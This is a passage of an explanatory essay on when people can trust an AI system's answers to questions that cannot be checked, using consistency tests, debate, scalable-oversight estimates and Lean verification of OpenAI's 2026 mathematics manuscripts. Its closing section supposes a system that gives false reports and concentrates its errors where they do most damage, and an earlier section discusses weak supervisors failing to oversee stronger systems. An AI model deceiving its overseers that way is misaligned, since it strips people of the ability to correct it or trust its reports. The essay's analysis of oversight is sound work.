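| Consequence | P; something that follows from P | P is no more likely than what follows from it |
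| And-or | P; Q; both; at least one | P + Q = both + at least one |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a well will strike water and a 60% chance that it won't. If there is water, the squared errors would be 0.4² and 0.6², which add up to 0.52, and the total would be the same if there is none. Saying 50% both times would have given 0.50 either way. So Lena can prove without drilling that the forecaster could have done better.

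A trader could also exploit the mistake. The forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is water, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there isn't. The trader sells both for $1.20 and pays out one dollar either way. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit available from such trades. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

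That makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy, but a consistent forecaster can still know nothing. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes all four checks in the table. Kadane's imaginary man, who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day, would also pass, and so would a system that had thoroughly learned one false theory. Developers could also train a system to avoid contradictions, which would make its consistency a poorer guide to its accuracy.

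Lena and Max can make the best use of these checks by running them on both kinds of question and comparing the results. If the system contradicts itself much more often where nobody can check the answers, a drop in accuracy becomes more likely. If it doesn't, and a system whose accuracy had dropped would have shown extra contradictions half the time, the odds of carry-over double. Lena's expectation then rises from 75% to 80% and Max's from 88.5% to about 89%, so the gap between them shrinks by roughly a third.

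### Questions that are only uncheckable for now

A tester can also imitate an uncheckable question by using one whose answer exists but isn't available. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, consisted of ten research problems in mathematics whose authors, experts in their fields, had already found solutions. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. It also notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, because a model must produce a whole argument, not just a short answer. A valid proof needn't resemble the author's own, so graders can't always judge an attempt by comparing it with the known solution.

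Ten problems is a small sample, and experts in these fields could still judge the attempts. A related method needs no secret answers and can use thousands of questions. Researchers sort questions by difficulty, train a system on the easy ones as if the answers to the hard ones were unavailable, and then use those answers to score it on the hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that language models trained this way often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions.

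This is encouraging for accuracy, but confidence may not carry over as well. Claude Opus 4.6's good calibration on ConfidenceBench didn't carry over to the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, even though both have answer keys.

Suppose a system's confidence had held up through five such steps, each to harder questions than the last. The reasoning that gave Lena a 95% chance of losing her next chess game would give an 86% chance (6/7) that the system's confidence will hold up at the next step. That assumes the next step is like the others. Lena and Max disagree about whether this is true of the step from hard questions with answers to questions without any.

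### Debate between systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed instead, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), that two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone. They hoped a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend, so the judge would only have to follow the argument that exposes it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which language models debated questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. So debate can convey information to people who lack it. But the judges could presumably have answered most of the questions by reading the text. A judge who couldn't understand the text would be closer to Lena's position.

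In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. The success rates fell as the gap grew. These are model-based estimates from rather artificial games, but they suggest that results from evenly matched debates are weak evidence about debates in which the system is far more capable than its judge.

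A debater may also be unable to find the flaw in an argument she knows must be wrong somewhere. If one step in a thousand-step argument is false and the judge has time to examine ten steps chosen at random, the judge has a 1% chance of seeing the false one. Debate therefore has the same weakness as the other tests of reliability. Researchers can count how often it leads judges to the truth on questions with known answers, but somebody still has to decide whether that success rate applies to questions without them.

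### OpenAI's mathematics release

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check some answers that people can't. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the set contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems.

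Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

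If a proof passes Lean's check, it doesn't matter whether the system that wrote it was 99% or 51% sure of the result, or believed it at all. Lena and Max would have nothing to disagree about. If there is no Lean proof and no expert has managed to read the manuscript, their estimates still differ, at 75% and 88.5%.

Using Lean does leave people something to check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks about any such proof:

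1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The largest example came a few weeks later. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the help of the AI model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much code, but the statement of the hypothesis was one line long and already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. People could therefore check that line themselves and use the kernels to check the rest. All of the kernels accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who rebuilt the files independently, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

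At the other extreme, OpenAI claimed on October 26 that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders can therefore judge the claim only by OpenAI's record.

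### What checking has found since

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of its October release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that one wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts to fix problems ranging from flawed proofs to an out-of-date citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says that its own audit found the sign error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. That article also mentions later corrections to manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions.

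The withdrawal rate, three out of 722 or about 0.4%, is not an estimate of the error rate. In late November, only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and the special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most striking results, still had no independent confirmation. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work it simplifies, said he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof (72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays his remarks from the Financial Times). Sutherland expects most of the release to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

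The Lean proofs have had problems too, though mostly of a different kind. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader of one of these papers who saw "comes with Lean code" and stopped checking would have been relying on the system's unchecked claim without knowing it.

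A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a similar mismatch in the Navier-Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September, where the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The Lean-checked results show that the model can prove difficult theorems, but the proofs that haven't passed are probably worse than average, because a wrong proof can't pass. Suppose 90 out of 100 proofs are right, and half of the right ones have passed. Of the remaining 55, 10 are wrong, or 18%. The proportion with a Lean proof may also vary by subject. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in or near number theory and found only one with a Lean proof.

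A random sample would be much more informative. If more than 5% of the unchecked proofs were wrong, sixty of them picked at random would include at least one wrong proof more than 95% of the time. Somebody would have to check all sixty, because skipping the difficult ones would bring back the selection problem. This is the same kind of test as the twenty answers that nearly settled the disagreement between Lena and Max.

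Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. That would help to show how accurately the model judges its own attempts. Its claims of success are informative if it made them for a few hundred problems and reported failure on the rest, but they carry very little information if it claimed to have solved nearly all 4,000 and people picked out the plausible attempts.

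Checking has also turned up pleasant surprises. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one OpenAI proof about the complexity of Boolean circuits solves a harder problem than the one the model was working on.

### Whether a person and a system could talk their way to agreement

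Aumann's theorem suggests that the person and the system could instead exchange opinions until they agree. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) works out how much communication this could take. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, must come within ε of each other on each of M objectives, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two agents and one objective, this is close to the question Aaronson answered.

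Nayebi has the agents build a common prior by exchanging messages, without assuming they start with one. Even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the time his procedure takes grows in proportion to the number of states the task could be in. A task with thirty independent yes-or-no features has about a billion states. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still reach agreement, but the resources they need grow exponentially. Nayebi also proves a lower bound showing that, under any procedure, the resources needed rise with the number of agents and objectives.

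His analysis of limited samples is closer to Lena's problem. When there are many possible states, any realistic sample will miss rare ones where mistakes are very harmful. He concludes that people should focus their checking on the cases that matter most for safety rather than spread it evenly.

These results assume that the agents are willing to state their real expectations, give or take some noise. They apply to a miscalibrated system but not to one that chooses its messages to mislead. As with Ann and Bob's die, the agents can also agree and still be wrong.

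### The case for deferring

The simplest argument for deferring is that people's records don't obviously carry over either. Lena may be right 80% of the time on questions whose answers can be checked, but she has no more evidence of her accuracy on the rest than the system has of its own. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Nobody knew how often referees are right when they are 99% certain of such a proof, and Hales worked until 2014 to have it verified by computer.

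Take yes-or-no questions again, with independent errors, and suppose the system is right on 95% of the questions people can check. The table gives the chance that the system is right when it disagrees with Lena on a question nobody can check.

| On uncheckable questions | System's accuracy | Lena's accuracy | System right when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both records carry over | 95% | 80% | 83% |
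| Only the system's drops | 60% | 80% | 27% |
| Both drop | 60% | 55% | 55% |

If hard questions make the system less reliable, they probably make Lena less reliable too, and the system may still be more likely to be right. She can refuse to defer on the strength of her record only if she has some reason to think her judgement declines less than the system's. She might have such a reason if the question is about her own family, for instance, or about what she values.

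Suppose Lena thinks her own accuracy would hold and that the system's record has a 50% chance of carrying over. She should then think the system is right in about 46% of their disagreements, so she would narrowly keep her own answer. Max, who thinks the record has a 95% chance of carrying over, would think the system is right in 78% of them and tell her to accept its answer. The disagreement itself lowers Lena's confidence that the record carries over, from 50% to 34%, because she and the system would disagree more often if its accuracy had dropped.

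Lena's reasoning doesn't violate Christensen's principle of Independence, because she could have worked it out before hearing the system's answer. She would violate the principle if she judged the system unreliable only on the questions where its answer contradicted hers.

### The case against deferring

The strongest reason for caution is that the system may report things it doesn't believe. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that it simply makes more mistakes in some areas than in others. If it gives false reports, its mistakes needn't be random and could be concentrated where they do the most damage. A modest chance of this hardly matters when Lena asks about a chess position, but it matters a great deal if she is about to hand over control of something she can't take back.

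Deferring to an AI system can also leave people less able to check it. If everyone adopts its answers, everyone shares its errors, and fewer people keep the skill to notice them. Two experts who both defer to the system no longer provide independent evidence. Lena can avoid some of this by writing down her own answer before she sees the system's, even when she intends to act on the system's.

Some mathematicians object to deference even when the answer is almost certainly right. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems with a Lean proof, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. He won't claim to *know* OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself. He says mathematicians build their intuition by trying to refute claims, and a certificate is no substitute for that work. Ana Caraiani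 of Imperial College similarly says that mathematics has always been about knowing why as well as what.

That is a good reason to keep studying the proofs, but not to doubt a theorem whose Lean proof has passed all of Buzzard's questions. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true should accept it. Friedman's scepticism applies more strongly to the manuscripts without Lean proofs, where a reader who tries to refute the argument might find a real mistake.

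People will want advice from AI systems on many questions, including some in politics and medicine, where nothing like Lean can check the answers. Lena can still ask for parts of an answer that she can check, such as a prediction for next year or a source she can look up, and trust the rest less if those parts turn out to be wrong. She can defer more readily where a mistake would do little harm and soon show up, because following the advice then also adds to the system's record. Where a mistake would be both hidden and permanent, she and Max may go on disagreeing about whether to follow the advice, and the thousand checked answers give neither of them a reason to change their mind.
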